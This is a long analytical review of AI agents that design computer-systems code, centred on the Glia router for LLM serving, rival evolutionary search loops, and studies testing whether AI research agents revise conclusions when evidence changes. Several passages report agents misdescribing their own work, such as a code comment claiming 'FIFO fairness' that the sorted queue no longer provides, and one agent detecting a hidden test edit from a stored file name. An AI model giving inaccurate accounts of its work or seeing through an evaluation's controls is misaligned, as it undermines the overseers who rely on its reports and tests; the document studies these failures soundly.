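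In one sense, the 2.8 seconds is a minimum for the delay that restarts cause, because other requests also wait while the GPU rebuilds the evicted request's cache. In a busy system, this indirect delay can be large. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the mean time in the system is the service time divided by the share of time that the server is idle. If a job takes one second, the mean is 20 seconds when the server is busy 95 percent of the time and 10 seconds when it is busy 90 percent of the time. A GPU cluster is more complicated, but it behaves similarly near its limit, where the team tested. If restarts wasted even 5 percent of the cluster's capacity, avoiding them could have saved many seconds.

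Nobody has published how much capacity the evictions wasted. The Researcher could have measured it by counting the tokens that GPUs processed a second time. The waste may have been small, since an evicted request keeps the text it has already generated.

The changes in speed between versions do not follow the number of restarts either. The version with almost no restarts was the slowest of the four. The tuned version cut the mean by about 10 seconds compared with LLQ, although the share of restarted requests fell only from 26 to 20 percent. This may be partly because the remaining restarts came early and wasted less work. It seems more likely that restarts are a side effect of keeping memory full, which also keeps the GPUs productive, and that the best setting allows some restarts.

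Nearly all of the gain came from shorter queueing. The mean queueing delay fell from 20 seconds to 3, and total response time fell by the same amount. The rest of the response time stayed at about 20 seconds, but it should have fallen if restarts had mainly wasted execution time, as the Researcher first supposed. The division is approximate because Hamadanian and colleagues do not define queueing delay precisely, and it may include the time a request waits after an eviction.

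Besides avoiding restarts, the final router shortens queues in two other ways. It puts short prompts first, which lowers the average wait even if the cluster does just as much work. It also holds requests at the router, so each one can go to whichever replica has room first. LLQ instead commits each request to a replica on arrival, and the request stays there even if another replica becomes free sooner.

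A later experiment provides separate evidence that request order matters on this workload. The team kept the new router, including its memory rule, and asked Glia to improve the scheduler inside each replica. Glia again ordered requests by prompt length instead of arrival time, and response time fell by another 25 percent.

The estimate of answer length, the central idea in the Researcher's breakthrough, seems to matter much less. Hamadanian and colleagues tested ratios from 0.2 to 1.0, which for a 400-token prompt changes the allowance for the answer from 5 blocks to 25. The mean response time was lowest at 0.6 (24.1 seconds) and highest at 0.2 (25.1 seconds). That difference is no larger than the gap between the 24.1 seconds and the original run's result of under 23 seconds with the same rule.

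Hamadanian and colleagues interpret the test as a sign that the router is robust, and it does help operators that a badly chosen ratio does little harm. But if a fivefold change in the forecast hardly affects the result, the forecast probably isn't responsible for much of the gain. A likely reason is that, in the code, the ratio has no effect on requests already running.

None of this refutes the diagnosis that memory was the bottleneck. Requests queue at the router because the replicas lack memory, and with unlimited memory there would be no queue to order. But it is doubtful that the remedy follows from the diagnosis, because a memory shortage can cause the queue even if keeping some memory free does little to shorten it.

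### The experiment that would separate the causes

An ablation could settle the question by changing the memory rule and the order of requests independently. This table shows the combinations and their published scores:

| Memory rule | Arrival order | Shortest prompt first |
|---|---|---|
| Send every request at once, as LLQ does | 40 s | Not published |
| Hold a request until its prompt fits, with no forecast or reserve | Not published | Not published |
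| Hold a request until the forecast fits and the reserve remains | Just above 30 s | Under 23 s |

The most useful missing result is for the middle row's router, changed to take the shortest prompt first. It would hold requests back and sort them, but would not forecast the answer or keep memory free. If it also finished in around 23 to 25 seconds, memory head-room would contribute little. A time of 35 seconds would strongly support the Researcher's explanation. The ratio test makes the first outcome more likely but leaves the question open, because it stopped at 0.2 and kept the 3 percent reserve throughout.

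This experiment would be easy to run, because setting the ratio and the reserve to zero in the published program produces exactly this router. The original run completed 20 simulations in under two hours, an average of less than six minutes each, including the agent's thinking time.

The upper right combination would be less informative than it looks, because LLQ sends each request on as soon as it arrives, so the router's queue is almost always empty and there is nothing to sort. This may explain why shortest-prompt-first did not stand out when the Researcher first tried it. Hamadanian and colleagues do not give its score, but if the test came before the Supervisor's first question, the gain was at most 3 percent, the best result up to then. Ordering could therefore have looked worthless in that test and still become valuable once another rule made requests wait at the router.

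No published test removes parts of the finished router, so the two scores in the bottom row are the closest thing to an ablation of it. Holding requests back appears to have gained about 10 seconds, and ordering 7 or 8 more. However, the scores come from different stages of a search, and the program may have changed in other ways between them. Hamadanian and colleagues did publish ablations of Glia itself, in which they removed the Supervisor or replaced the Researcher with an ordinary coding agent, but those tests measure what the agents contribute to the search.

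A fair comparison would also need a small change to the program, because the final version stops as soon as the first request in the queue does not fit. In arrival order, one very long prompt could then hold up everything behind it. A 4,000-token prompt needs 400 blocks under the head-room rule, so the router would have to wait until some replica had that much free memory. If the tuned version already stopped at such requests, part of the gain from shortest-prompt-first came from removing a delay that the head-room rule had created. One could measure that part by running the arrival-order version twice, once stopping at a request that does not fit and once skipping past it.

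### A readable design and a verified explanation

Hamadanian and colleagues describe Glia's designs as interpretable, and the router's code supports this. A reader can work through a decision by hand, as in the example above, and predict which replica will receive a request. To verify why the router performs well, someone also has to test the proposed explanation against others that would account for the same score.

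The agent's code comments give a small example of the difference. The program sorts the queue by prompt length, then stops if the first request does not fit. In a comment, the agent explains that stopping preserves "FIFO fairness". FIFO means first in, first out, so the request that has waited longest should go next, and in a later comment the agent calls the first request in the queue the oldest. But because of the sorting, a 50-token prompt that arrived a moment ago goes ahead of a 4,000-token prompt that has waited for a minute. If short prompts keep arriving, the long one may wait much longer.

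The comment gives the wrong reason for the stopping rule. In a sorted queue, the first request needs the least memory, so if it fits nowhere, none of the others will fit either. The rule is harmless and saves some work. The comment was probably correct in an earlier version that kept requests in arrival order, and the agent didn't update it when it added the sorting. An operator who had promised customers fair treatment and read only the comments would misunderstand the system.

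Hamadanian and colleagues also described the router incorrectly at first. In the October 2025 version of their paper, they wrote that the router estimates the ratio of answer length to prompt length as it runs, and holds requests back when the ratio passes a threshold and available memory falls below a certain level. The code printed in the same paper uses a fixed ratio and has no such threshold. As written, the memory condition would also apply whenever more than 3 percent of memory was in use, which is nearly always. The May 2026 version corrects the description and leaves the code unchanged. The program is short enough that anyone could find the mismatch by comparing the description with the code, which is an advantage of readable designs. But readers can't tell from the code how many of the 17 seconds came from each rule.

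The router beat LLQ again on real GPUs, but the team tested the whole design at once, so this result also leaves the question open. Hamadanian and colleagues remark that the router helps less when memory is plentiful and requests are short. That fits both explanations, because few requests wait at the router under those conditions, so ordering them would also bring little benefit.

The two explanations lead to different predictions for other kinds of traffic. Suppose a company summarises reports of similar length on GPUs that are short of memory. It should still see most of the gain if that gain comes mainly from memory head-room, but should lose most of it if the gain comes mainly from putting short prompts first, because the prompts are too similar for their order to matter. A company that receives many short questions and a few very long documents could see a large improvement in mean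 response time while the people who sent the documents wait longer than before. Adjusting the memory reserve would not help those people.

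## Whether hypothesis-driven loops avoid false paths

The Glia team's claim about false paths concerns how a search proceeds, but nearly all the published evidence measures how good the final program is. An agent can waste most of its experiments and still end with an excellent router, or reason well throughout and fill its context window before finding one. Judging the claim first requires separating false paths from the other ways a search can go wrong.

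### What counts as a false path

Whether a line of work is a false path depends on what the agent could have known at the time, so a failed experiment alone does not show that the agent followed one.

ShinkaEvolve took a fairly clear false path in the Berkeley task of spreading the parts of a large model over GPUs. The program also had to copy the busiest parts so that several GPUs could share their work. Cheng and colleagues report that the search kept switching between copying rules, one of which copied the least-used parts. Copying those parts does nothing to relieve the busy ones, which is clear from the task description alone.

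Other failures can produce the same poor score for different reasons:

- **A reasonable trial fails.** In a task about running jobs across several cloud regions, OpenEvolve spent rounds 5 to 12 on programs that cut costs aggressively. They looked promising until jobs fell too far behind to meet their deadlines. It would have been hard to know how much delay the jobs could absorb without trying.
- **The search stops too early.** Glia's Researcher nearly did this in the run where it had reached 28 seconds against a target of 22.
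- **The search settles in a local optimum**, a design that every small change makes worse although a very different design would be better. In a task about reordering database tables, OpenEvolve never scored above 0.74 when every island started from the best published design. When the islands started from programs with different structures, one of them reached 0.7755.

Better reasoning about evidence should reduce false paths. Encouragement can keep an agent from stopping too early, and varied starting points help it avoid getting stuck in local optima. So if Glia scores higher than its competitors, it matters which of these problems it has reduced.

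One result from the router run is harder to classify. The first head-room router was slower than the baseline, LLQ, and a rule that kept only improvements would have dropped it. The Researcher was right to continue, because restarts had almost vanished and the router still had two values to tune. But the same result counted against the Researcher's hypothesis that restarts were making the system slow, since the system became slower once they were mostly gone.

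A score-driven loop might also have kept that router. ShinkaEvolve kept the zigzag pattern even though it brought no gain at first. In the table-reordering task, Cheng and colleagues added a repair step to OpenEvolve. One program had hit the 600-second time limit, but after repair it finished in 2.6 seconds and was the best of its run.

In the other episode, the Researcher tested shortest-prompt-first early and set it aside, though it later became half of the final design. Setting it aside was reasonable because the evidence at the time gave no reason to keep it. The idea became valuable only after another rule made requests wait.

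The run contains a short false path. The Researcher guessed that uneven memory use was causing restarts and wrote several routers to even it out. The simulator's log already recorded every GPU's memory use at each routing decision, so the Researcher could have checked the guess without running anything. It later reported that average use had stayed above 90 percent, which leaves little room for imbalance. The first of these routers is hard to fault, since a test took only minutes. But the restarts persisted, and the Researcher kept trying to even out memory use until the Supervisor asked why.

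### The argument behind the claim

Hamadanian and colleagues don't set out their argument formally, but it comes to this:

1. A score does not show why a design works or fails.
2. Detailed measurements from inside a run do show why.
3. An agent that knows why will waste fewer experiments.

If two programs differ in one line and run on the same workload, the difference between their scores is the effect of that line. This comparison is a controlled experiment, even if nobody understands how the line works, and it provides evidence about causes that a single score cannot. OpenEvolve often makes small edits of this kind, so its records contain a good deal of causal information. The loop uses this information poorly because many edits change several things at once and the model receives only a handful of earlier programs.

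Telemetry is useful for narrowing the list of possible causes, but it does not show causes by itself. The restarted requests were slower than the rest, but some would probably have been slow without a restart. To find out how much of the delay restarts caused, someone would have to change the restarts and hold everything else constant.

The most convincing part of the argument is that knowing a cause reduces wasted experiments. Once the Researcher had concluded that the whole cluster was accepting too much work, it could dismiss every router that merely moved requests around. A search that varies programs might have tested dozens of them. But a wrong diagnosis rules out good designs just as efficiently, and a single run has no alternative line of work to fall back on. Whether diagnosis helps on balance depends on how often it is right, and the final scores are only indirect evidence of that.

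### How Glia and its competitors scored

Hamadanian and colleagues ran each method ten times on the routing task, first with a limit of 15 simulations and then with 100. The table shows the mean response time of each run's best router, averaged over runs, and the share of runs that matched the human expert's design.

| Method | 15 simulations | 100 simulations | Runs that reached the expert's level |
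|---|---|---|---|
| Glia, best of several runs | – | 25.5 to 25.7 s | 10 of 10 |
| Glia, single run | 35.6 s | 35.6 s | 5 of 10 |
| FunSearch | 38.6 s | 32.5 s | 5 of 10 |
| OpenEvolve | 43.2 s | 39.2 s | 3 of 10 |
| Evolution of Heuristics | 44.7 s | 41.8 s | 1 of 10 |

These times are not directly comparable with the 40 seconds that LLQ took in the run described earlier. Hamadanian and colleagues state that Glia's best router is 2.2 times faster than LLQ, which implies that LLQ took about 56 seconds in these experiments. OpenEvolve started from LLQ, so its time of 43.2 seconds was an improvement.

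With 15 simulations, a single Glia run was ahead of everything else, but the evolutionary methods had barely started searching. Evolution of Heuristics had an initial population of 20 programs, so it could not finish testing them. OpenEvolve divided its programs among six islands, so each island had only two or three. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an evolutionary search takes false paths. It is still useful to an engineer who can run only 15 tests, for instance because each one occupies a real GPU cluster.

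With 100 simulations, FunSearch overtook the single Glia run, which could not use the extra budget. Only the version of Glia that keeps the best of several runs still did better. FunSearch also roughly matched Glia on the slowest requests. Its routers finished 99 percent of requests within 212 seconds, compared with 208 seconds for the parallel version of Glia and 213 for the sequential version.

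Glia did well on another task, using a newer model, GPT-5. The task was to route long prompts across eight larger GPUs and produce the first token of 90 percent of answers within 1.5 seconds. The standard rules and the human expert's earlier design failed to meet this limit, but Glia met it in all ten trials. This is good evidence that the method can cope with a changed problem. It doesn't help compare the methods, because the team did not run FunSearch or the other loops on that task.

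### Four attempts against one

The jump from 5 successes in 10 to 10 in 10 needs no explanation beyond repetition. When each run succeeds half the time, ten groups of four would all include a success a little more than half the time, so a perfect record is unsurprising. More generally, if a single run succeeds with probability p and runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the success rates above, that gives:

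| Method | One run | Two runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glia, single run | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| FunSearch | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| OpenEvolve | 30% | 51% | 76% |
| Evolution of Heuristics | 10% | 19% | 34% |

Only Glia received this treatment in the published comparison. Whether that was unfair depends on whether simulations or model fees are the tighter constraint. The four Glia runs shared a budget of 100 simulations, whereas FunSearch's success rate appears to come from runs of 100 simulations each, so four attempts would need about 400. That difference would be a large advantage for Glia on a real cluster. In a simulator, model fees may matter more. Four parallel Glia runs cost about $20 and one FunSearch run costs less than $10, so the same money would pay for at least two FunSearch runs, with a 75 percent chance of success. The team's limit of $30 would pay for at least three, with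 a chance of about 88 percent.

The success rates are uncertain. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 81 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The true rates of Glia and FunSearch could therefore differ considerably in either direction, and OpenEvolve's 3 in 10 is not clearly worse than either.

The failed Glia runs are the most informative about false paths. Single runs averaged 35.6 seconds. If the successful half averaged between 25 and 30 seconds, the other half must have averaged between about 41 and 46, which is no better than the typical result of OpenEvolve or Evolution of Heuristics. The failed runs had the same instructions, tools and telemetry as the successful ones.

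Hamadanian and colleagues acknowledge that the Researcher may pursue unproductive directions, lose focus or stop too soon. They run several copies to make it less likely that all the agents "go astray". The extra runs do not prevent false paths within any single run. Evolutionary searches use islands, which are separately evolving populations, for much the same reason.

### What the ablation separates

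The ablation of Glia helps show what each part contributed. The coding agent was Codex, running on o3. One version also had summarisation, which condenses earlier work so that the agent can continue beyond the limit of its context window.

| Version | Mean response time |
|---|---|
| Complete single-run Glia | 35.2 s |
| Researcher without Supervisor | 36.9 s |
| Coding agent with summarisation | 38.9 s |
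| Coding agent | 43.6 s |

The plain coding agent's result shows that access to telemetry is not enough. The agent could read the logs and add measurements just as the Researcher could, yet it scored about the same as OpenEvolve after 15 simulations. Adding the Researcher's instructions, along with any other differences between Codex and Glia's software, improved the result by 6.7 seconds, and adding the Supervisor improved it by another 1.7 seconds.

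Some of that gain may have come from running for longer. The plain coding agent stopped early, and the Researcher ran fewer simulations without its Supervisor. Summarisation kept the coding agent running for longer and improved its result by 4.7 seconds, more than half of the 8.4-second gap to the complete system. Stopping early is a different problem from following a false path. The remaining 3.7 seconds are the best available estimate of what Glia's way of working adds beyond longer runs, but the estimate is rough because the two agents also differ in other ways.

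Hamadanian and colleagues interpret the summarisation result differently. They argue that condensing the record discards the reasons behind earlier experiments, so the agent repeats itself, and they write in one caption that summarisation "degrades final performance". But by their own numbers, the agent did better with summarisation than without it. Their explanation could still be right about why the agent did no better than 38.9 seconds. To test it, they would have to add summarisation to Glia itself and see whether the result got worse.

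A similar test could show how the Supervisor helps. The team could replace it with a few lines of code that send the word "continue" whenever the Researcher pauses. If the result stayed at about 35 seconds, the Supervisor would be helping by keeping the Researcher working. If it rose towards 37, the improvement would be coming from the Supervisor's questions and reminders, as it seemed to in the router run.

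### The same ideas in FunSearch's router

Hamadanian and colleagues print one of FunSearch's programs as an example of opaque design, without giving its score. It is indeed hard to read, with well over a dozen adjustable numbers, but its main ideas are close to Glia's:

| Decision | Glia's router | FunSearch's router |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of answer length | 0.6 times the prompt length | Running average for each of three groups of prompt lengths |
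| Order of requests | Shortest prompt first | Smallest expected total of prompt and answer first |
| Condition for sending a request on | At least 3% of memory stays free | Forecast use stays below 103% of memory |
| Choice of GPU | Lowest forecast memory use | Lowest weighted sum of memory use, unprocessed prompts, queue length and memory shortfall |
| If a request does not fit | Stop | Try the next one |

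FunSearch arrived at memory forecasts, short-first ordering and admission control without stating or testing a hypothesis. One explanation is that the underlying model had already learned these standard scheduling ideas and needed only a hint that memory was the problem. FunSearch's prompt supplied that hint, whereas Glia's Researcher found the mechanism on its own. Giving both systems the same description of the problem would show how much that discovery helped.

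FunSearch's program also seems to contain remnants of a false path. It gives evicted requests priority in the router's queue, lowers their cost when it chooses a GPU, and lets them exceed the normal memory limit. According to the prompt, however, an evicted request returns to the queue of the GPU that was processing it. The router never handles it again, so none of these three rules can have any effect, and the model could have worked this out from the prompt when it wrote them.

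The rules do nothing, so they don't change the score, and a search that selects by score won't favor removing them. Hamadanian and colleagues complain about this kind of waste when they describe programs that "don't make logical sense". FunSearch still found good designs, but the useless rules make the program harder to understand. An agent that checked how often each rule fired would have found the problem from a single run.

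### Random sampling as a competitor

If score-driven loops waste much of their effort, very simple methods should be able to perform about as well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two such methods. Independent sampling asks a model for many programs from the same prompt and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, randomly selects some that ran without error, and adds them to the next prompt. Neither method favours high-scoring programs until the final choice.

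With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. With 50 programs per method, each of these two simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems. Sequential sampling also beat AIDE, a search system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, but independent sampling matched or beat it in only two.

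The study has some weaknesses. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem because of the cost, and it mixed cheaper models with the stronger one that both simple methods used throughout. But Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and the system's lead developer helped with the runs, so poor handling probably doesn't explain its results.

Gideoni and colleagues suggest that a search which builds each program on earlier ones can be led in poor directions, and that independent samples are less prone to this. This is one of two possible reasons they give for the result on the optimisation problems, and they did not test it. If it is right, it also applies to Glia, where each step of a run depends on the last. Best-of-N samples whole investigations independently, and the large gain it brought to Glia fits this explanation.

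The prompt mattered as much as the method in one of their tests. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert hints, such as where to put the larger circles. The search reached the best known result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that just described the problem. In two systems tasks studied by Cheng and colleagues, progress stalled after about ten rounds, and scores improved by 28 and 48 percent after a researcher suggested a better approach in the prompt. The difference between Glia's prompt and its competitors' therefore matters when comparing their results.

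How a person sets up the problem can matter even more. On one mathematical problem, all the methods lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to search a wider class of functions, all the methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

Gideoni and colleagues did not test Glia or any computer-systems task, so their results do not show that random sampling could design a good router. Hamadanian and colleagues provide some evidence that it could not. They sampled 100 programs from several models with a detailed prompt and report that the results were consistently worse than the human expert's design. With the same kind of prompt, FunSearch reached the expert's level in half of its runs, so its method of keeping and improving good programs probably helped on this task.

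### How much the task and the model matter

The Glia comparison covers one task with one main model, and the Berkeley results suggest caution in generalising from it. Cheng and colleagues tested three score-driven loops on ten tasks with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, running each combination three times. The table shows four of the tasks. The number after ± is the standard deviation, which measures how much the three runs differed.

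| Task | Model | Human design | OpenEvolve | GEPA | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing models on GPUs (higher is better) | GPT-5 | 21.89 | 26.23 ± 0.00 | 26.19 ± 0.07 | 26.26 ± 0.00 |
| | Gemini | 21.89 | 26.24 ± 0.01 | 26.16 ± 0.03 | 26.25 ± 0.01 |
| Meeting deadlines cheaply (lower is better) | GPT-5 | 101.7 | 112.7 ± 4.2 | 99.1 ± 1.5 | 107.2 ± 1.7 |
| | Gemini | 101.7 | 107.4 ± 2.7 | 95.7 ± 0.5 | 105.0 ± 5.0 |
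| Copying data between clouds (lower is better) | GPT-5 | 626 | 927 ± 171 | 690 ± 74 | 955 ± 125 |
| | Gemini | 626 | 708 ± 40 | 720 ± 46 | 950 ± 73 |
| Controlling network congestion (higher is better) | GPT-5 | 69.0 | 92.2 ± 4.8 | 69.0 ± 0.0 | 89.5 ± 18.7 |
| | Gemini | 69.0 | 115.2 ± 13.2 | 74.5 ± 9.5 | 84.7 ± 7.7 |

All three loops scored about the same at placing models on GPUs. On the other tasks their scores differed widely, and the ranking changed from task to task. OpenEvolve was the best at controlling congestion and the worst at meeting deadlines. When Gemini replaced GPT-5 in the task of copying data between clouds, OpenEvolve's average cost fell by almost a quarter, which took it from much worse than GEPA to slightly better.

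Cheng and colleagues count OpenEvolve as best in 9 of the 20 combinations of task and model, ShinkaEvolve in 8 and GEPA in 6. These counts add up to 23, although they mention only one tie. Their published means give 10 for OpenEvolve, 7 for GEPA and 4 for ShinkaEvolve. With only three runs per combination, many of the differences are too small to show which loop is better.

GEPA's results bear most directly on Glia's argument, because GEPA shows the model what happened in individual tests. Cheng and colleagues attribute its success on tasks with many separate test cases to this feedback. With GPT-5, GEPA was the best on all four tasks they name, but with Gemini it was clearly the best on only one and tied on another. On the congestion-control task with GPT-5, it never improved on the published program it started from, because noisy scores led it to reject nearly all its proposals. Detailed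 feedback seems to help when it is reliable and the model can use it.

The Glia team did not compare their system with GEPA or ShinkaEvolve, so OpenEvolve's poor results on the routing task could reflect a general weakness of score-driven search or just a poor match between OpenEvolve and that task. The team also chose the competitors' settings and ran the comparison themselves, which is normal for a first publication but means the systems may have been tuned unequally.

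### Long searches that lose their way

Cheng and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures in 420 records from their score-driven runs. Three of the categories concern the search itself: settling too early on one design, repeating similar designs without progress, and making random or contradictory edits. Repetition is the closest to following a false path, because the loop keeps trying similar designs after storing scores that show the idea does not work. The published list does not give frequencies, so it is unclear how much of a typical run is lost this way.

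Other researchers are working on the problem by improving score-driven search. PACEvolve (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) aims, according to its title, at "long-horizon progress-aware consistent evolution", meaning long searches that track their progress. A loop that recorded why each idea had failed and gave that record to the model would have some of the advantages that Hamadanian and colleagues claim for Glia, without Glia's limit of a single context window.

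Nobody has yet published a count of false paths for either kind of loop, but one is feasible because both kinds leave complete records. Engineers could read each record one experiment at a time, without seeing later results, and judge whether the evidence so far justified the next experiment. Several engineers would have to judge the same records to see whether they agree. The records would also need their comments and formatting removed so that the engineers could not easily tell which system they were reading. In the router run, they would probably approve the first memory-balancing router and object to a later one.

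The count would have to include failed runs, for which Hamadanian and colleagues report only averages. If half of Glia's runs end at around 45 seconds because the Researcher fills its context window while following a sound idea, more memory would solve the problem. If the Researcher has instead settled on a wrong diagnosis, more memory would only let it pursue that diagnosis for longer.

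## Whether agents change their minds when the evidence does

An agent that has settled on a wrong diagnosis can still recover if it revises the diagnosis when results contradict it. Following a hypothesis-driven loop does not guarantee this, because an agent can state a hypothesis, run an experiment and write a page of analysis, then reach the same conclusion it would have reached without the experiment.

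The record of a single run cannot show whether an agent's answer depended on the evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proves this with two imaginary agents that behave identically on the original data. Only one of them would have answered differently if the data had been different, but anyone who sees only the original run has to judge them alike.

Zhang and Li therefore test an agent by editing its data and running it again:

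- If the edit changes only irrelevant details, such as the order of the rows, the conclusion should stay the same.
- If the edit removes the evidence for the conclusion, the agent should change the conclusion or say that the data no longer support one.
- If the edit reverses the evidence, the conclusion should reverse too.

Three edits to the log from Glia's router run could test whether an agent's diagnosis follows the evidence. The first, an irrelevant change, would renumber the four GPUs. The second would remove the evidence by deleting the record of which requests restarted. The third would reverse it by swapping response times so that restarted requests averaged 37 seconds and the others 48. An agent that still blamed restarts for the slowness after the last edit would be relying on something other than the log.

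### How often agents use what they find

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) evaluated agents in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. Four domains, including molecular simulation, mostly require the agent to carry out a known procedure. Three require it to form and test hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, finding which ions a solution contains, and working out a hidden circuit of resistors. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between.

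They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that assembles a model's prompts, runs its commands and returns the results.

To study the reasoning, they sampled 626 runs and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on. The model then linked related steps with arrows, such as from a result to a judgement based on it, or from a hypothesis to its revised version. The rates below come from searching these diagrams for set patterns. For example, a result with no arrow to any later step counted as ignored evidence.

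| Share of runs in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% | 68% |
| Made a claim it never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% | 53% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% | 71% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% | 26% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% | – |

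The rate for ignored evidence overstates the problem, because a run counts as ignoring evidence if the agent leaves even one result unused. This may be why Claude, which was the most successful of the three models and ran the most commands, has the highest rate. The labelling rules also count every tool output as evidence, apparently even a message confirming that a file was saved. That would help explain why agents ignored evidence more often in procedural domains (82 percent of runs) than in hypothesis-driven ones (60 percent).

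An agent isn't always wrong to keep its first hypothesis, which may be right. The 26 percent for revision is a share of all runs, including those in which no evidence contradicted the agent's hypothesis. Claude revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41 percent of runs and left a contradiction unresolved in 23 percent, so it may have responded to contrary evidence more often than not.

Three experts checked the labels on 25 runs and agreed with 95.7 percent of them. They seem to have judged only the labels and arrows that were present, but most of the faults are missing arrows. The labelling model was told to leave out an arrow when unsure, and it received only 20 messages at a time, so it could easily miss the agent's use of a result much later. Both would make agents look worse. The paper's appendix also opens with quite different rates, including revision in only 4 percent of Claude's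 runs. Its detailed table gives the 41 percent above and is consistent with the main text, so the table's figures are probably the right ones, though they are rough.

### The misread directory

In one published example, GPT-4o failed in a way that is hard to label. It had to simulate silicon atoms, which required a file describing the forces between them.

1. It listed the folder of force files and got four names, one of which was SW.
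2. It took SW to be a file with the Stillinger-Weber force formula and put that path in its script. SW was in fact a directory.
3. Several errors and rewrites followed.
4. A later script pointed to Si.sw, a file inside that directory. This time the simulation stopped because all eight atoms had been lost.
5. The agent suggested that it had heated the material too fast or had not let it settle for long enough, and said it would adjust both.

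Ríos-García and colleagues count six hypotheses and no revisions in this run, and write that the mistaken belief about SW persisted to the end. But the script in step 4 uses the correct kind of path, so the agent had stopped acting on that belief. It did so without stating a new hypothesis, and the labelling can only detect revisions that the agent puts into words. Similarly, in Glia's router, the agent started sorting requests by length but left the old comment about fairness in place.

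The heating explanation is a clearer failure. If the agent changes the heating rate and the settling time together and the simulation then works, it won't know which one caused the problem. It also proposed both causes without evidence.

### How much the scaffold matters

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these habits come from the model and that better scaffolds alone cannot fix them. They gave each model questions that measured its reasoning ability in each domain, then used the results to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1 percent, and the scaffold for 1.5 percent.

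The 1.5 percent applies to two scaffolds that barely differ. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and commands as a single text, and in the other it sends commands through a structured interface. Neither includes anything like the Glia Researcher's instructions to run controlled experiments and investigate surprises. Ríos-García and colleagues say that more elaborate scaffolds are outside the scope of their study. The calculation also predicts whether a run succeeds, not whether the agent revises its beliefs.

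Another of their experiments comes closer to testing belief revision. They replayed all but the last step or two of a failed run and let the agent continue from there. In the spectra and ion tasks, it then succeeded in at most 12 percent of attempts. They take this as a sign that earlier mistakes anchor the agent. However, the replay also repeats the earlier actions, which use up a limited sample in the ion task, so the agent may sometimes have had too little left for new tests.

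*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a scaffold can help agents respond to conflicting evidence. The study examined a ReAct agent's failed runs on two benchmarks and found that in about a quarter of them, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. The study's scaffold, EpiCompass, stores each hypothesis as a formula that a computer can run. After every experiment, it reruns all the hypotheses on all the data so far and marks which results support or contradict each one. When the agent first submits an answer, it must review this record and can then revise the answer or run more tests.

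EpiCompass beat ReAct and two other methods on three benchmarks of simulated science when all four used the same three models and experimental budgets. On two of the benchmarks, it raised accuracy by up to about 20 percent relative to the best competitor. It also reduced failures to revise, but this explains only part of its higher scores, because EpiCompass also generates and compares several hypotheses at a time.

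### Removing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li applied their test to 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they calculated which answer the data supported, edited the files and repeated the calculation to confirm that the edit had worked. They also had to remove traces of the edits, because during development one agent discovered an edit from a file name stored inside a compressed file.

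One question is which gene marks endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li either removed the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the data, or reversed it by swapping PECAM1's values with those of PAX7, another of the four options, so that the data pointed to PAX7.

The table shows the results for five models, each tested three times per question. An answer counts towards evidence-grounded accuracy only if the agent gets it right on the original data, changes or flags it when the evidence is removed, and follows the evidence when it is reversed.

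| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Flagged missing evidence | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |

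The agents easily passed the test with irrelevant edits. The Claude models gave the same answer 98 percent of the time, as often as when they ran twice on unchanged data. Changes in their answers after other edits are therefore unlikely to be random. These models averaged 95 percent accuracy, but their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged 41 percent.

Haiku, the least accurate model, has the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because once the evidence was gone, it often switched to another answer without saying that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure that requires an explicit warning about the missing evidence, every agent scores between 17 and 28 percent.

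Prior knowledge seems to explain much of the gap. On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 percent, about the level of guessing, while their accuracy with data hardly changed. They also followed reversed evidence in 93 percent of runs, up from 58 percent with the real names. So the agents could analyse the data well enough, but when they recognised the genes, they often relied on what they already knew instead.

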